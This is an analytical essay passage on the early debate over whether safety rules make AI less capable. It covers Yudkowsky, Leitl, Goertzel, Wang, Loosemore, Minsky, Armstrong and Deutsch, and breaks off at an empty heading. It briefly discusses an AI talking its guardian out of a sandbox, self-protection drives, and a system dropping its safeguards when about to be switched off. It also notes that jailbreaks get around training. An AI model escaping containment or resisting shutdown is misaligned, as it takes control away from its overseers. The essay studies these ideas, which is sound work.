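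Each AI then redesigns the part of itself that handles goals. Yudkowsky's AI can rebuild its goals in the new system, because the reasons for them are spread throughout its knowledge. Bostrom's AI has nothing to rebuild its goal from, so it may keep a worse goal system, or it may decide that the goal was a leftover of the old design and drop it.

A speed limit illustrates the problem. Suppose a delivery robot must stay below 20 km/h because at higher speeds it cannot stop within five metres. Better brakes then let it stop within five metres from 30 km/h. A robot that knows the reason for the limit can calculate a new one, but a robot with only the rule must either stay below 20 km/h, which wastes time, or discard the rule and have no limit.

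Yudkowsky conflated driving too slowly, which is a loss of performance, with discarding the limit, which is a loss of control. His example is a good argument for giving a machine the reasons for its rules, but a weaker one for giving it no rules. He also admitted that if either designer had done the job properly, the AI would have asked for advice before changing its goals.

A precaution that depends on a reason lasts only as long as the AI accepts that reason. In March 1999 Yudkowsky drafted an instruction to keep certain precautions "forever, or as long as you can", and remarked that it came perilously close to an absolute command. He accepted the instruction because the AI would know the justification for it. But he expected that justification to become obviously false once the AI was superintelligent, so the protection would end when the AI was most powerful.

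*Coding a Transhuman AI* states most plainly that rules reduce ability, in a passage that Dan Fabulich quoted to Finlayson in November 1999. It says that coercions spread through the system, "either reducing the AI to idiocy or breaking the coercion system". Fabulich explained that a rule needs further code to stop the AI from rewriting it, then more code to stop the AI from ignoring that code, and so on until the rules break or the AI is "too stupid to be interesting". The quoted passage adds that the rules would run into halting problems because they could not determine what a piece of code will do, so coercing an AI would take a considerably more intelligent one.

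Whether this is right depends on the rule. A guard enforcing "do not use the network" only has to block the connection, but one enforcing "do no harm" must predict the consequences of the AI's actions, and no program can do that for every other program. Finlayson had proposed hard-wired laws and a "sandbox", like the one the programming language Java uses to confine programs. A sandbox blocks certain operations whatever their purpose, so it does not have to analyze the program. It may limit what the AI can do, but it does not require the growing pile of code that Fabulich described.

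In a reply that John Thomas (1999) quoted, Fabulich asked how Finlayson would like to be hard-wired to serve someone much stupider. He also cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which could not think "outside the box" because its mission was all-important. Thomas added Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which machines ordered to guard people from harm remove all risk from human life and make it meaningless. But Williamson's machines take over the world, which suggests that they are very able and that their rule was badly chosen.

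Yudkowsky joined the thread on 24 November with two arguments against the sandbox. First, he thought it would fail, because he was almost certain that a superintelligence could talk its guardian into letting it out. Second, he said that a system without a sandbox is easier to build and that he intended to build one, "and therefore I or someone else will get there first". He thought humanity would have to face an unrestrained superintelligence sooner or later, and he saw no reason to take dangerous risks to delay that by a few years.

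This second argument concerns the builders' workload. If a sandbox adds a month to a project, a rival who leaves it out may finish a month earlier, but the AI inside the sandbox is not necessarily less intelligent. Later arguments about races between laboratories have the same form.

### "If it's friendly, it's less than useful"

In September 2000 list members discussed why an AI would want to be friendly. Eugene Leitl, who posted from a University of Munich address, expected AI to come out of an evolutionary process. The first AI on the network, Leitl wrote, would fill it with mutated copies of itself. Copying is much faster than adding computers, so the copies would soon compete for space and the less fit would disappear.

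J. R. Molloy had suggested breeding only from the friendliest AIs. Leitl replied that the only AI that mattered would be the one that entered a loop of self-improvement, and that it would wipe out all the others before it diversified. On 28 September he wrote that the method that makes an AI powerful also makes it less than friendly, and added, "If it's friendly, it's less than useful."

Leitl used "useful" to mean useful in a fight. Molloy had imagined owning a robot that would protect its owner. Leitl answered that a robot able to fight off a superhumanly fast and clever enemy would have to be as flexible as that enemy, and also unpredictable, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Such a robot would be indistinguishable from its enemy. This claim is about contests between machines and does not apply to an AI that designs bridges.

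Leitl's evolutionary argument does not depend on friendly AIs being less intelligent either. Suppose two kinds of program are equally clever and start in equal numbers. The ruthless kind grows by 10 per cent in each round of copying, and the friendly kind by 5 per cent, because it leaves other people's computers alone. After 100 rounds, the ruthless programs outnumber the friendly ones by about 105 to 1. The friendly programs fall behind only because nobody controls which programs get copied. Developers of language models do control this, since they choose what to reward in training and which model to release.

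Molloy had "no use for unfriendly genius" and noted that clever people often work for rich and stupid ones. Leitl asked in return whether Molloy worked for rabbits, and what people could offer a superhuman AI that it could not get for itself. He said he was trying hard to think of reasons why AIs would turn out friendly, and could not find any.

### "Will" and "won't"

Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about this in June 2002, in a thread titled *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*. By then Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and wanted to build what he called a Friendly AI, one designed so that its own goals are benevolent. Leitl asked him where he would get the "action constraints" for the "enforcer". Yudkowsky rejected both terms and told Leitl to start from a human moral philosopher instead of a steam shovel.

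On 9 June Leitl described the picture behind his question. An agent follows a path through the space of everything it could do. An arbiter compares the directions open to the agent with some ethical standard and blocks some of them. The arbiter can physically stop an action or adjust the agent's planning so that the agent never forms the intention. Leitl counted both as constraints, and held that if Yudkowsky's design did not constrain the path from outside, it had no measurable effect. He said his description fitted the philosopher and the steam shovel equally well, and even a pebble in a lunar crater.

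That generality weakens the point, because anything that does one thing rather than another follows a narrower path than it could have. An AI built only to make money is also constrained in this sense, so calling a benevolent AI constrained doesn't show that benevolence limits an AI more than any other aim would.

Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI is made more of "will" than "won't", because its builders create "positive decisions, not a set of constraints". He also asked whether the agent in Leitl's picture was the AI or the people living under it. Leitl's arbiter looked to him like the Sysop Scenario, his own earlier speculation about a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all matter in human space and prevent anyone from being harmed without their permission. That arrangement would restrict people, whether or not anything restricted the AI. Leitl objected chiefly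 to this arrangement, because he thought absolute enforcement was evil whatever the rules were and expected a fixed moral consensus to bring stagnation. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would learn the process by which its programmers reach and improve their moral conclusions, rather than copy the conclusions themselves.

### Friendliness as the only goal

He had worked out this reply a year earlier, at nearly book length, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Creating Friendly AI* no longer asked for a mind without basic rules. In this design, Friendliness is the AI's only top-level goal, and everything else the AI wants has value only as a means to it. The AI improves itself, for example, because a more capable Friendly AI can do more good. Friendliness therefore never has to overrule another goal, since a plan that does not serve it has no appeal. Yudkowsky compared this with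 people crossing a road, who do not need a clause forbidding them to pave it over because they know what they want. His slogan, "Not Thou Shalt Not. I Will Not," came from a golem in a Terry Pratchett novel.

He also ruled out any safety method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he thought it would fail in the long run. On this view, constraining an AI by limiting its intelligence would be bad for safety as well as bad engineering.

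The new top-level goal is a coercion by Yudkowsky's own 1998 test, because pure logic does not lead to benevolence. His design reduces the difficulty by having the AI treat its current idea of friendliness as correctable and its programmers' statements as evidence of what they meant. Christiano's later defence of corrigibility relies on a similar idea. But somebody still has to choose to start the AI with the wish to find out what people mean.

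An AI with a single fixed goal can still be persistently curious, provided that its programmers know roughly how often exploration succeeds. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI which was curious only when it expected a particular answer "would truly be crippled". His remedy was for the programmers to tell it that curiosity rarely succeeds but is sometimes enormously valuable. Suppose the AI is 98 per cent sure that exploring succeeds once in a thousand tries, and otherwise believes that exploring never succeeds. Each failure lowers its confidence so little that it is still 90 per cent sure after 1,694 failures in a row, and it takes 6,086 to bring it down to 10 per cent. If one discovery is worth the effort of 5,000 tries, exploring remains worthwhile until the AI's confidence falls below 20 per cent, which takes more than 5,000 failures.

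*Creating Friendly AI* also contains the closest thing in the dispute to an estimate of how much safety would reduce an AI's performance. Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed AI of this kind would never be more than 1 per cent slower than one with an "associational" goal system, and would behave more intelligently. In an associational system, desire for one thing spreads to others that merely occur with it. An AI that liked loud noises and had seen lightning accompany thunder might flash its screen on and off without caring that no noise followed. Such a system is easy to outperform, so a fairer comparison would be with an AI that had equally orderly goals but no concern for people. Yudkowsky asserted that Friendliness would add no significant overhead there either, but he had no experimental evidence for either claim.

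### Whether a goal is a constraint by another name

Any rule can be rewritten as a goal. Suppose a system picks the most valuable plan its rules permit. If the rules are removed and every plan they forbade is given a lower value than any plan they permitted, the system will make the same choice. Leitl was therefore right that "will" and "won't" can be equivalent for any single decision.

A rule and a goal can lead to different choices when the rule doesn't cover everything it is meant to prevent. Suppose a robot delivers parcels near a school, and its programmers either forbid it to cross the playground or give it the goal of delivering without endangering children. The table shows how it would score three routes. Under the goal, the score is the value of the delivery minus the danger.

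| Route | Value of the delivery | Danger to children | Score under the rule | Score under the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 10 | 6 | Forbidden | 4 |
| School garden | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Road | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot with the rule drives through the garden because the rule doesn't mention it, while the robot with the goal takes the road. Judged on deliveries alone, the robot with the goal loses 2 points and the robot with the rule loses 1, so the goal is the tighter restriction. Yudkowsky's distinction moves the restriction into the system's goals, but someone who cares only about speed will find it just as inconvenient.

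Neither robot has become less intelligent, since both can find all three routes and could describe the quickest if asked. But more intelligence would help the robot with the rule find gaps in it, and would help the robot with the goal find safer routes. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore answers the claim that safety must set a mind against itself, but it leaves Leitl's argument standing, because a robot that takes the road will still lose customers to one that crosses the playground.

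All this assumes that the programmers can state the goal correctly. If they forget to count the danger in the garden, the robot with the goal will drive through it too. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, accept that an AI could be programmed to want what people want, but say the difficulty is specifying what that is. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore discussed whether a mind that keeps learning can hold on to such a goal on another mailing list, SL4.

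### One premise, opposite policies

Several members believed that safety would handicap an AI project, but they disagreed about what to do. In 1999 Yudkowsky took this as a reason to build AI without restraints. In 2002 Lee Corbin feared that the winning team would leave out the "unnecessary" parts that might keep him alive, so he wanted to encourage teams to build in something nice. Leitl replied that getting an AI to the point of runaway self-improvement was so hard that a team could succeed only with very few constraints. He wanted to discourage all such teams, though he thought AI at the level of insects and small mammals was fairly safe.

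Leitl had already proposed detailed rules in 2000. He wanted governments to regulate programs that evolve by mutating machine instructions, and to enforce the rules more strictly as computers became more powerful. Researchers would work in secure buildings with no network connection. Data could enter but not leave, and staff would destroy old hard drives on site with thermite. Leitl said these measures would contain infectious code, not an AI, and might at best buy time.

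By 2001 Yudkowsky wanted safety built in, but he still opposed regulation. *Creating Friendly AI* argued that the only rules a government could enforce would be unworkable ones in the style of Asimov. In June 2002 he added that attempts to slow AI down would hold back universities before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. Michael Roy Ames (2002) called Leitl's slowdown "totally impractical", pointing to the millions of computers around the world. Leitl thought the effort required was too large for a secret project to succeed. Events so far support his view, given how many chips it now takes to pretrain a frontier model.

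No one on the list could measure what a safety rule did to a general AI, because none existed. In 2000 Molloy reminded Leitl that AI "does not actually exist" and asked how Leitl could know what it would do. During the 2002 exchange Hal Finney observed that Leitl and Yudkowsky both assumed significant progress fairly soon, when there was little evidence that AI was on a successful path.

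## Fixed goals in a system that learns: the cognitive-architecture debate

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, covering its kinds of memory, reasoning, learning and motivation and how they affect one another. From 2002, three designers of such architectures, Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore, questioned the idea behind Yudkowsky's Friendly AI that a single top-level goal could govern a mind permanently. They expected a general intelligence to keep revising its ideas, including the ones that make up its goals.

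Suppose an AI must protect people. It needs some notion of what a person is and what counts as protection, and both notions may change as it learns about embryos, brain damage or digital copies of minds. If they change, the AI will do different things to fulfil the same written goal.

This doubt leads most directly to the claim that learning will change whatever goal the programmers choose. The designers did not always separate that claim from another, that a mind unable to change its goals would be less capable.

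### Novamente and the drift of meaning

In March 2002, after Yudkowsky had asked him to write about the goals of Novamente, his AI design, Goertzel posted part of a book draft to the SL4 mailing list. The design stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links, and each goal was a node. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) described two settings that would put the goal MaximizeFriendliness above the others. Programmers would supply its node with constant activation, so that the system pursued it avidly. They would also encourage links that class other goals under Friendliness, so that the system might study chemistry, for example, as a way of being friendly. Together the settings would approximate the hierarchy that Yudkowsky wanted.

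Yudkowsky expected such an AI to preserve its Friendliness when it rewrote itself, because it would make every change with Friendliness in mind. Goertzel pointed out that a rewrite can also alter the AI's judgement. If a small mistake leaves the AI slightly worse at telling what is friendly, the AI will use that worse judgement to guide the next rewrite. He thought such an error was almost inevitable. Even without errors, the AI's idea of friendliness might drift a little with each successful change.

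An obvious precaution is to add a second goal of never letting the concept of Friendliness change much. Goertzel expected this to be very difficult because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. The Friendliness node itself could stay the same while the nodes around it, such as those for harm, consent or happiness, changed meaning.

Goertzel did not say so in the post, but if the meaning of Friendliness depends on every other concept, the only way to keep it perfectly fixed is to stop the system from learning anything. A perfectly fixed goal would then be incompatible with general intelligence. The argument does not rule out a goal that stays roughly the same as the system learns. A person who learns that whales are mammals changes their concept of a fish, and through it many others, but remains just as opposed to murder.

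Goertzel tentatively proposed keeping the AI in constant contact with friendly people, since people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions. If each rewrite moves the AI's idea of friendliness one unit further from its programmers' idea in the same direction, the gap after 100 rewrites is 100 units. If conversation closes half of the gap after each rewrite, the gap never reaches 2 units. The remedy fails if people do not notice the gap, or if the AI stops accepting their account of what friendliness means. Goertzel himself said that the remedy could not be shown to solve the problem completely.

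### NARS and goals that outlive their reasons

*Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) as a general-purpose system that adapts and works with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS can revise any belief when the evidence changes. Pei Wang of Temple University designed it so that its goals can change too.

Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which come from outside the system, from derivative goals, which the system works out for itself. A household robot shows how the second kind arises:

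1. The robot has an original goal, to keep the house warm.
2. It finds a relevant belief, that a full woodshed helps to keep the house warm.
3. It raises the "desire-value" of a full woodshed, a number that sums up how desirable this is in view of all the goals considered so far.
4. If the number is high enough, filling the woodshed becomes a goal.
5. From then on the robot handles the new goal independently, and keeps no permanent record of its origin.

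If the owner later installs electric heating, the robot may go on chopping wood. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and traces it to the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea of functional autonomy. He allows it partly because a system with limited resources cannot remember and recheck the origin of every goal. A full woodshed may also serve another goal, or become useful again when the electricity fails.

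Programmers could instead permit only those derived goals that the system can prove consistent with its original ones. Wang accepts that this is possible but says it would produce machines without any intelligence, like conventional computers. He writes of goal alienation, "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together." As evidence, he notes that people enjoy music and games for their own sake, although these probably began as means to something else, and that many high achievers take pleasure in the work itself.

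Wang stated more directly than anyone else in this debate that a safety constraint destroys intelligence. But Wang compares two extremes, and a system could check only some of its goals. Suppose the robot derives 1,000 goals in a day and needs a minute to check each one against its instructions. Checking them all takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, while checking the 20 that could injure someone takes 20 minutes. The human examples show that alienated goals can be valuable, but Wang needs to show that intelligence requires them. A mathematician who worked only for money might still prove good theorems.

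Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, used the same reasoning to argue against Yudkowsky's hope that an AI could remain knowably stable in its goals through many self-modifications. A general-purpose system must handle problems for which it lacks knowledge and time, so it cannot foresee every result of its actions, consider all its goals before each decision, or keep a full history of how it derived them. Wang concluded that designers are responsible for the goals they put in, but that those goals do not dominate an AI's effect on society.

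Wang also answered Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any AI would develop goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources. Wang agreed that such goals would probably form, but proposed to keep them from becoming dominant. This is also a safety constraint, and Wang evidently thought it was compatible with intelligence.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, debated the practical implications with Wang in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Wang argued that a friendly AI would result mainly from proper education, because designers can no more guarantee a safe AI than parents can guarantee that their baby will never become a criminal.

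### Loosemore's motives and weak constraints

In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) divided a mind into an intelligence and an underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. The default motive is curiosity, without which the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles". An AI that could read its own design would know which module caused each of its desires, and could switch those modules on and off.

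Brian Atkins, another member of the SL4 list, objected that an AI would have no reason to override its own goal. If it wants only to make paperclips, he asked, at what point in its processing does it decide to do otherwise? Loosemore answered that under stress he sometimes shouted at his son, then regretted it and wished he could switch off his "anger module" for good. He said that this wish came purely from self-knowledge and needed no new motive, and that an AI's first motives would therefore probably not determine its final ones.

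The example fits Atkins's view at least as well. A parent who regrets shouting presumably loves the child, so one motive conflicts with another. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no second motive. Loosemore then predicted that an AI free to choose its motives would lean slightly towards compassion, because other choices risk wiping out all sentient life. That prediction also assumes that the AI already cares whether sentient life survives.

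Loosemore added that an AI too dim to realise it could switch off its violent motives would not be heading for superintelligence anyway. This connects intelligence with goals only weakly, because a highly intelligent AI may well have to know that it could change its motives, but it can know this without wanting to change them.

By 2011 Loosemore's emphasis had moved to stability. *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (Loosemore, 2011) described human thinking as "weak constraint relaxation", in which large numbers of simple elements keep adjusting to their neighbours until the whole settles into a state that satisfies most of the constraints between them, with no single constraint being decisive. The senses hold some elements in place, and the motivational system pushes on others, so that the mind wants certain things. If the mind starts out broadly sympathetic to people, a bizarre new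 motive would break so many constraints that the mind would settle back to where it was. Loosemore proposed to copy this arrangement from people but leave out selfishness and aggression.

A motive can be more reliable when it depends on many constraints instead of a single rule. Suppose a motive follows the majority of 11 constraints, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, while a single rule with the same error rate is wrong once in ten. The arrangement would preserve a cruel motive as firmly as a kind one, however, and its advantage disappears if the constraints share a fault, as they might if they all came from the same misleading lessons.

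In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay readers were discussing in May 2015, Loosemore argued that a mind of many weak constraints would be more intelligent as well as more stable. He was attacking a well-known scenario in which an AI told to maximise human happiness forcibly puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He replied that a superintelligent AI would know that its own reasoning is fallible. If it ignored overwhelming evidence that this plan came from a programming error, it would have ignored inconvenient evidence on other occasions, and could hardly have become superintelligent. A mind of many weak constraints works entirely by checking for such inconsistencies.

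On this view, more constraints make a mind more capable, the reverse of the usual argument. But Loosemore's constraints are relations between pieces of knowledge, so they are more like inductive bias than a ban. One reader also found a gap in the argument against the happiness machine: the AI might fully understand that its programmers meant something else, but have no goal that makes this matter. An AI has a reason to correct a factual mistake, because the mistake gets in the way of its goals, but it has no such reason to correct a badly chosen goal.

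Loosemore acknowledged that nobody had built an AGI on these lines, and offered the world's seven billion people as working examples. If he was right about how people think, these examples show that such minds can be generally intelligent but, as he had conceded in 2011, not that they are safe. He expected logic engines to lose out to something closer to a neural network, and this has held up well, since today's leading models are neural networks. Those models differ from his design in many ways, but jailbreaks easily get around their training, which suggests that spreading a motive over many connections is not enough to make it stable.

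### Minsky's censors

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, had already argued in 1980 that a mind needs prohibitions in order to think well. His paper *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* starts from Freud's theory that mental "censors" keep forbidden wishes out of consciousness and that jokes slip past them. Minsky thought that people censor faulty reasoning in the same way. For example, someone might reason that ten is nearly eleven, eleven is nearly twelve, and so on up to a hundred, so ten must be nearly a hundred. Each step looks sound, and Minsky saw no elegant way to repair the reasoning. He held that people learn not to repeat the step more than a few times.

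He sketched a mechanism in which an "A-brain" senses and acts on the world, while a "B-brain" observes and acts on the A-brain. The B-brain can detect that the A-brain is going in circles without understanding what its thoughts are about. A crude censor suppresses a bad thought once it occurs. A better one learns to recognise the states of mind that lead up to the thought, and intervenes while other lines of thought are still open.

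Minsky preferred prohibitions to better general rules because changing a general method to fix one failure usually makes it less useful elsewhere. A child has to learn not to grab a sibling's toy, but the prohibition must not be so broad that he never takes things he wants, "lest he become helpless". Minsky guessed that people accumulate millions of censors, which may make up a large part of what they know.

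The essay also deals with top-level goals. Asking why one wants what one wants leads to an endless regress, and Minsky thought that people learn to dismiss the question. He remarked that no purely rational argument would persuade a mother to give several years to an infant. He suggested that attachment may be stored in a special kind of memory that changes only over years. A mind with such a memory could learn slowly about a few things, which would reduce the drift that Goertzel feared, while still learning quickly about everything else. Minsky also noted the drawback that people remain infatuated against their better judgement and need a year or two to adjust to a loss.

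Minsky offered a theory but no experiments. Most of the censors he describes also help the thinker succeed, which a safety rule need not do. His account still counts against the view that forbidding a thought always makes a mind weaker.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had for a time held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. The Institute helped fund OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of Novamente. In 2010, people sympathetic to the Institute filled the comments on his blog with warnings that building AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everybody. His reply, written that October, appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

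He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably safe, will very probably end the human race. Having found no clear statement of the reasons for it, he reconstructed them:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon depart from them.
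3. An AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI began with a provably friendly design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. Human values had changed throughout history and seemed fairly robust to him. He expected gradual progress toward human-level AGI, which would leave time to learn from early systems.

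He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Such a proof would depend on the current laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody has. He also strongly suspected that a system with realistic computing resources can reach high general intelligence only if it has some "fundamental unpredictability". He cited neuroscience and his own design work as support but gave no details. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power.

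However, a system can behave unpredictably and still have a predictable goal. Someone playing against a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves but knows it will try to win. If Goertzel was right, nobody can forecast everything an intelligent system will do, but its goals might still stay fixed.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their abilities. People could then decide whether to continue or pause. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) developed this into a programme for making friendly AGI more likely, though not guaranteed. Their recommendations included ethical teaching suited to the AI's stage of development, and slow early self-improvement with people closely involved.

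Goertzel and Pitt also recommended stable top goals. The AGI would derive its other goals from these and devote a significant share of its activity to them. The rest of its activity could be spontaneous, subject to a check for harmful effects. In 2002 Goertzel had argued that the surrounding network of concepts would make Friendliness drift. In 2012 he and Pitt treated the network as a protection, because concepts that describe a goal well enough could influence the system in a similar way even if someone removed the goal. Which effect is stronger may depend on the architecture. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs to have more explicit and orderly goals than people do, so they can hardly have believed that stable goals prevent a system from being intelligent.

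### Final goals and instrumental goals

The usual answer to claims that intelligence determines an agent's goals or makes it abandon them is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He grants that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. A safety rule as complex as that second goal would also cripple an agent.

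Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that there is some goal no efficient agent could ever pursue, even if a highly motivated human society had a million years and huge resources to design such an agent. They must also believe that the society itself could not pursue that goal, which contradicts most of what we know about people.

The orthogonality thesis, generally cited as a warning that a clever AI need not be kind, also implies that one can be. A benevolent goal therefore does not by itself limit intelligence. Wang accepts something close to this. *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls intelligence "morally neutral", because a system's values come from its original goals and its experience.

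The distinction between final and instrumental goals also helps clarify Wang's argument about alienation. A traveller who hears that a bridge has closed takes another road to the same town. Insisting on the bridge would be stupid, but its closure is no reason to give up on the town. In NARS the distinction does not last, because a means can become an end. Wang shows why this is efficient for a system like his, but not that every general intelligence must work this way.

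Goertzel objected to separating goals from intelligence at all. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Muehlhauser discussed an AI whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by the standards of someone with different goals, and that the AI would be unlikely to change it.

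Goertzel's more concrete reason for doubt was that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so a real intelligence would probably rely partly on other processes, which might shift it from some goals to others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and said that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view.

Armstrong's thesis does not settle their disagreement, because it concerns which agents can exist, and he explicitly leaves aside how an agent's intelligence and goals change over time. So a benevolent superintelligence may be possible but not stay benevolent.

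### Proposals for a test

The designers supported their claims mostly with analogies and with reasoning about their own designs.

| Claim | Concerns | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness changes its meaning as the AI rewrites itself (Goertzel) | Stability | The structure of Novamente |
| Self-understanding can override a built-in motive (Loosemore) | Stability | A father's regret at losing his temper |
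| Many weak constraints keep motives steady (Loosemore) | Stability | A theory of the human mind |
| Minds of that kind are also more capable (Loosemore) | Intelligence | The existence of people |
| A ban on goal alienation is a ban on intelligence (*A General Theory of Intelligence*) | Intelligence | Human culture and the economics of limited resources |
| High intelligence requires some unpredictability (IEET) | Intelligence | Neuroscience and design work, without details |

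Loosemore proposed an experiment in an October 2005 message that Michael Wilson quoted on the SL4 list. Researchers would build small cognitive systems with different motivational systems, let them interact in simple virtual worlds, and observe how stable they were, whether they cooperated and how they responded to threats. Wilson thought the idea was reasonable but "ridiculously unsafe". He argued that nobody could design a stable Friendly motivational system by trial and error, and that the attempt would probably get everyone killed.

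By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt were using OpenCog to control characters in a virtual world, with drives for energy, certainty and company. They had not chosen these drives to promote friendliness, and the work was at an early stage. None of these designers reported testing how a protected top goal affects intelligence, which would require comparing two copies of the same learning system, one with such a goal and one without, on problems unfamiliar to both.

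### Goals about goals

Goertzel (2024) returned to the question, using some mathematics, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. He rejects unchangeable components and guardrails for AGI at or above the human level. He argues that the adaptable parts of a system will often find ways around the fixed parts, and that an AGI could persuade or bribe someone else to change what it cannot change itself. He would instead give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its own goals change.

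The simplest metagoal is to make each change in the goals smaller than the last. Let *G*(*t*) be the system's goals at time *t*, *N* the interval between comparisons, and *d* a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The system tries to ensure that

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)),

where *c* is a fixed number below 1. Suppose that *c* is 0.8 and the first change measures 10 units. The next must be smaller than 8 units, the one after that smaller than 6.4, and so on. All the changes together cannot exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 units. The goals therefore settle down, but they may do so as much as 50 units from where they started.

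Chance events would disturb a real system, so Goertzel expects small fluctuations that never quite stop. He thinks the metagoal would still prevent unbounded drift. But the condition compares the goals only with their recent past, and a thousand changes of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 100. Goertzel lists other ways the scheme could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, a rare shock might overwhelm it, or the measure *d* might leave out something important. For instance, a measure that covered only the Friendliness node would show no change while the concepts around the node drifted, as he had feared in 2002.

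Another kind of metagoal, for "moderated goal evolution", lets the goals keep changing but limits the size of each step. The system searches for changes to itself that respect the limit. To do this it has to predict its own behaviour, so Goertzel argues that it would avoid becoming too complex to understand itself. He counts this as an advantage, but it also restricts the designs the system can adopt, and might exclude some that would be more intelligent. Goertzel only sketches his proofs and leaves the experiments for later.

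He expects real systems to mix these metagoals. If a system's ordinary goals went badly unmet for long enough, it would accept faster change. If neither metagoal seemed to leave it a way to survive or grow, it could set both aside. The protection would then lapse when the system was under the greatest pressure, perhaps including when people were about to switch it off.

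## Creativity and the freedom to think anything

Goertzel and Wang doubted that a learning mind would keep the goals its designers gave it. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computation, holds that a general intelligence must be free to think anything, including that its goals are wrong. He made this argument in a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version. He wrote that anyone who builds a program whose thinking cannot violate predetermined constraints is trying to "engineer away the defining attribute of an intelligent being", namely creativity.

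### Conjecture, criticism and rewards

The fullest version comes from Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. Its steps are as follows:

1. Thinking means creating explanations, and people do this by conjecture and criticism. They guess, then look for faults in their guesses.
2. This search has no predetermined objective. Objectives are ideas too, and the thinker creates and revises them along the way.
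3. Nobody can therefore say in advance which ideas the search will need, so the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI.
4. Rewards and punishments from outside tie the search to an objective that someone else has fixed.
5. If they dominated an AGI's decisions, they would be "poison" to it, as they are to creative thought in people.

The first step comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and Deutsch illustrates it with imitation. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what they are for. Bayesian updating, which adjusts confidence in existing guesses as evidence arrives, cannot supply a guess that nobody has made yet.

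Deutsch concedes that narrowing a program's options works for narrow AI. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's design of 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more tightly to moves likely to lead to a win. This fits the earlier point that a restriction can help a limited search. But a chess program's goal never changes, whereas an AGI could play for the most interesting position instead of a win, or give up chess and invent another game.

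The third step does not follow from the second. If nobody knows which ideas will matter, any ban might exclude a useful one, but that does not mean every ban destroys creativity. The size of the risk depends on how ideas lead to one another. Suppose a discovery lies at the end of a chain of 50 ideas, and a rule forbids one idea in a hundred at random. The chain survives with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the rule blocks about 39 per cent of such discoveries. That is a good reason to take Deutsch seriously. However, if three separate chains lead to the same discovery, the chance that at least one survives is about 94 per cent. Safety rules also concentrate on a few subjects, such as weapons, rather than forbidding ideas at random, so they would do most of their damage in those subjects.

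Deutsch's argument also concerns what a mind may think, whereas many safety rules restrict what a system may do. A novelist can plan a murder in detail without being free to commit one. Deutsch accepts restrictions on actions, since he expects courts to fine criminal AGIs as they fine people. His argument therefore does not apply to a rule against transferring money without permission, unless the system needs to transfer money to test an idea.

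### Slavery and ability

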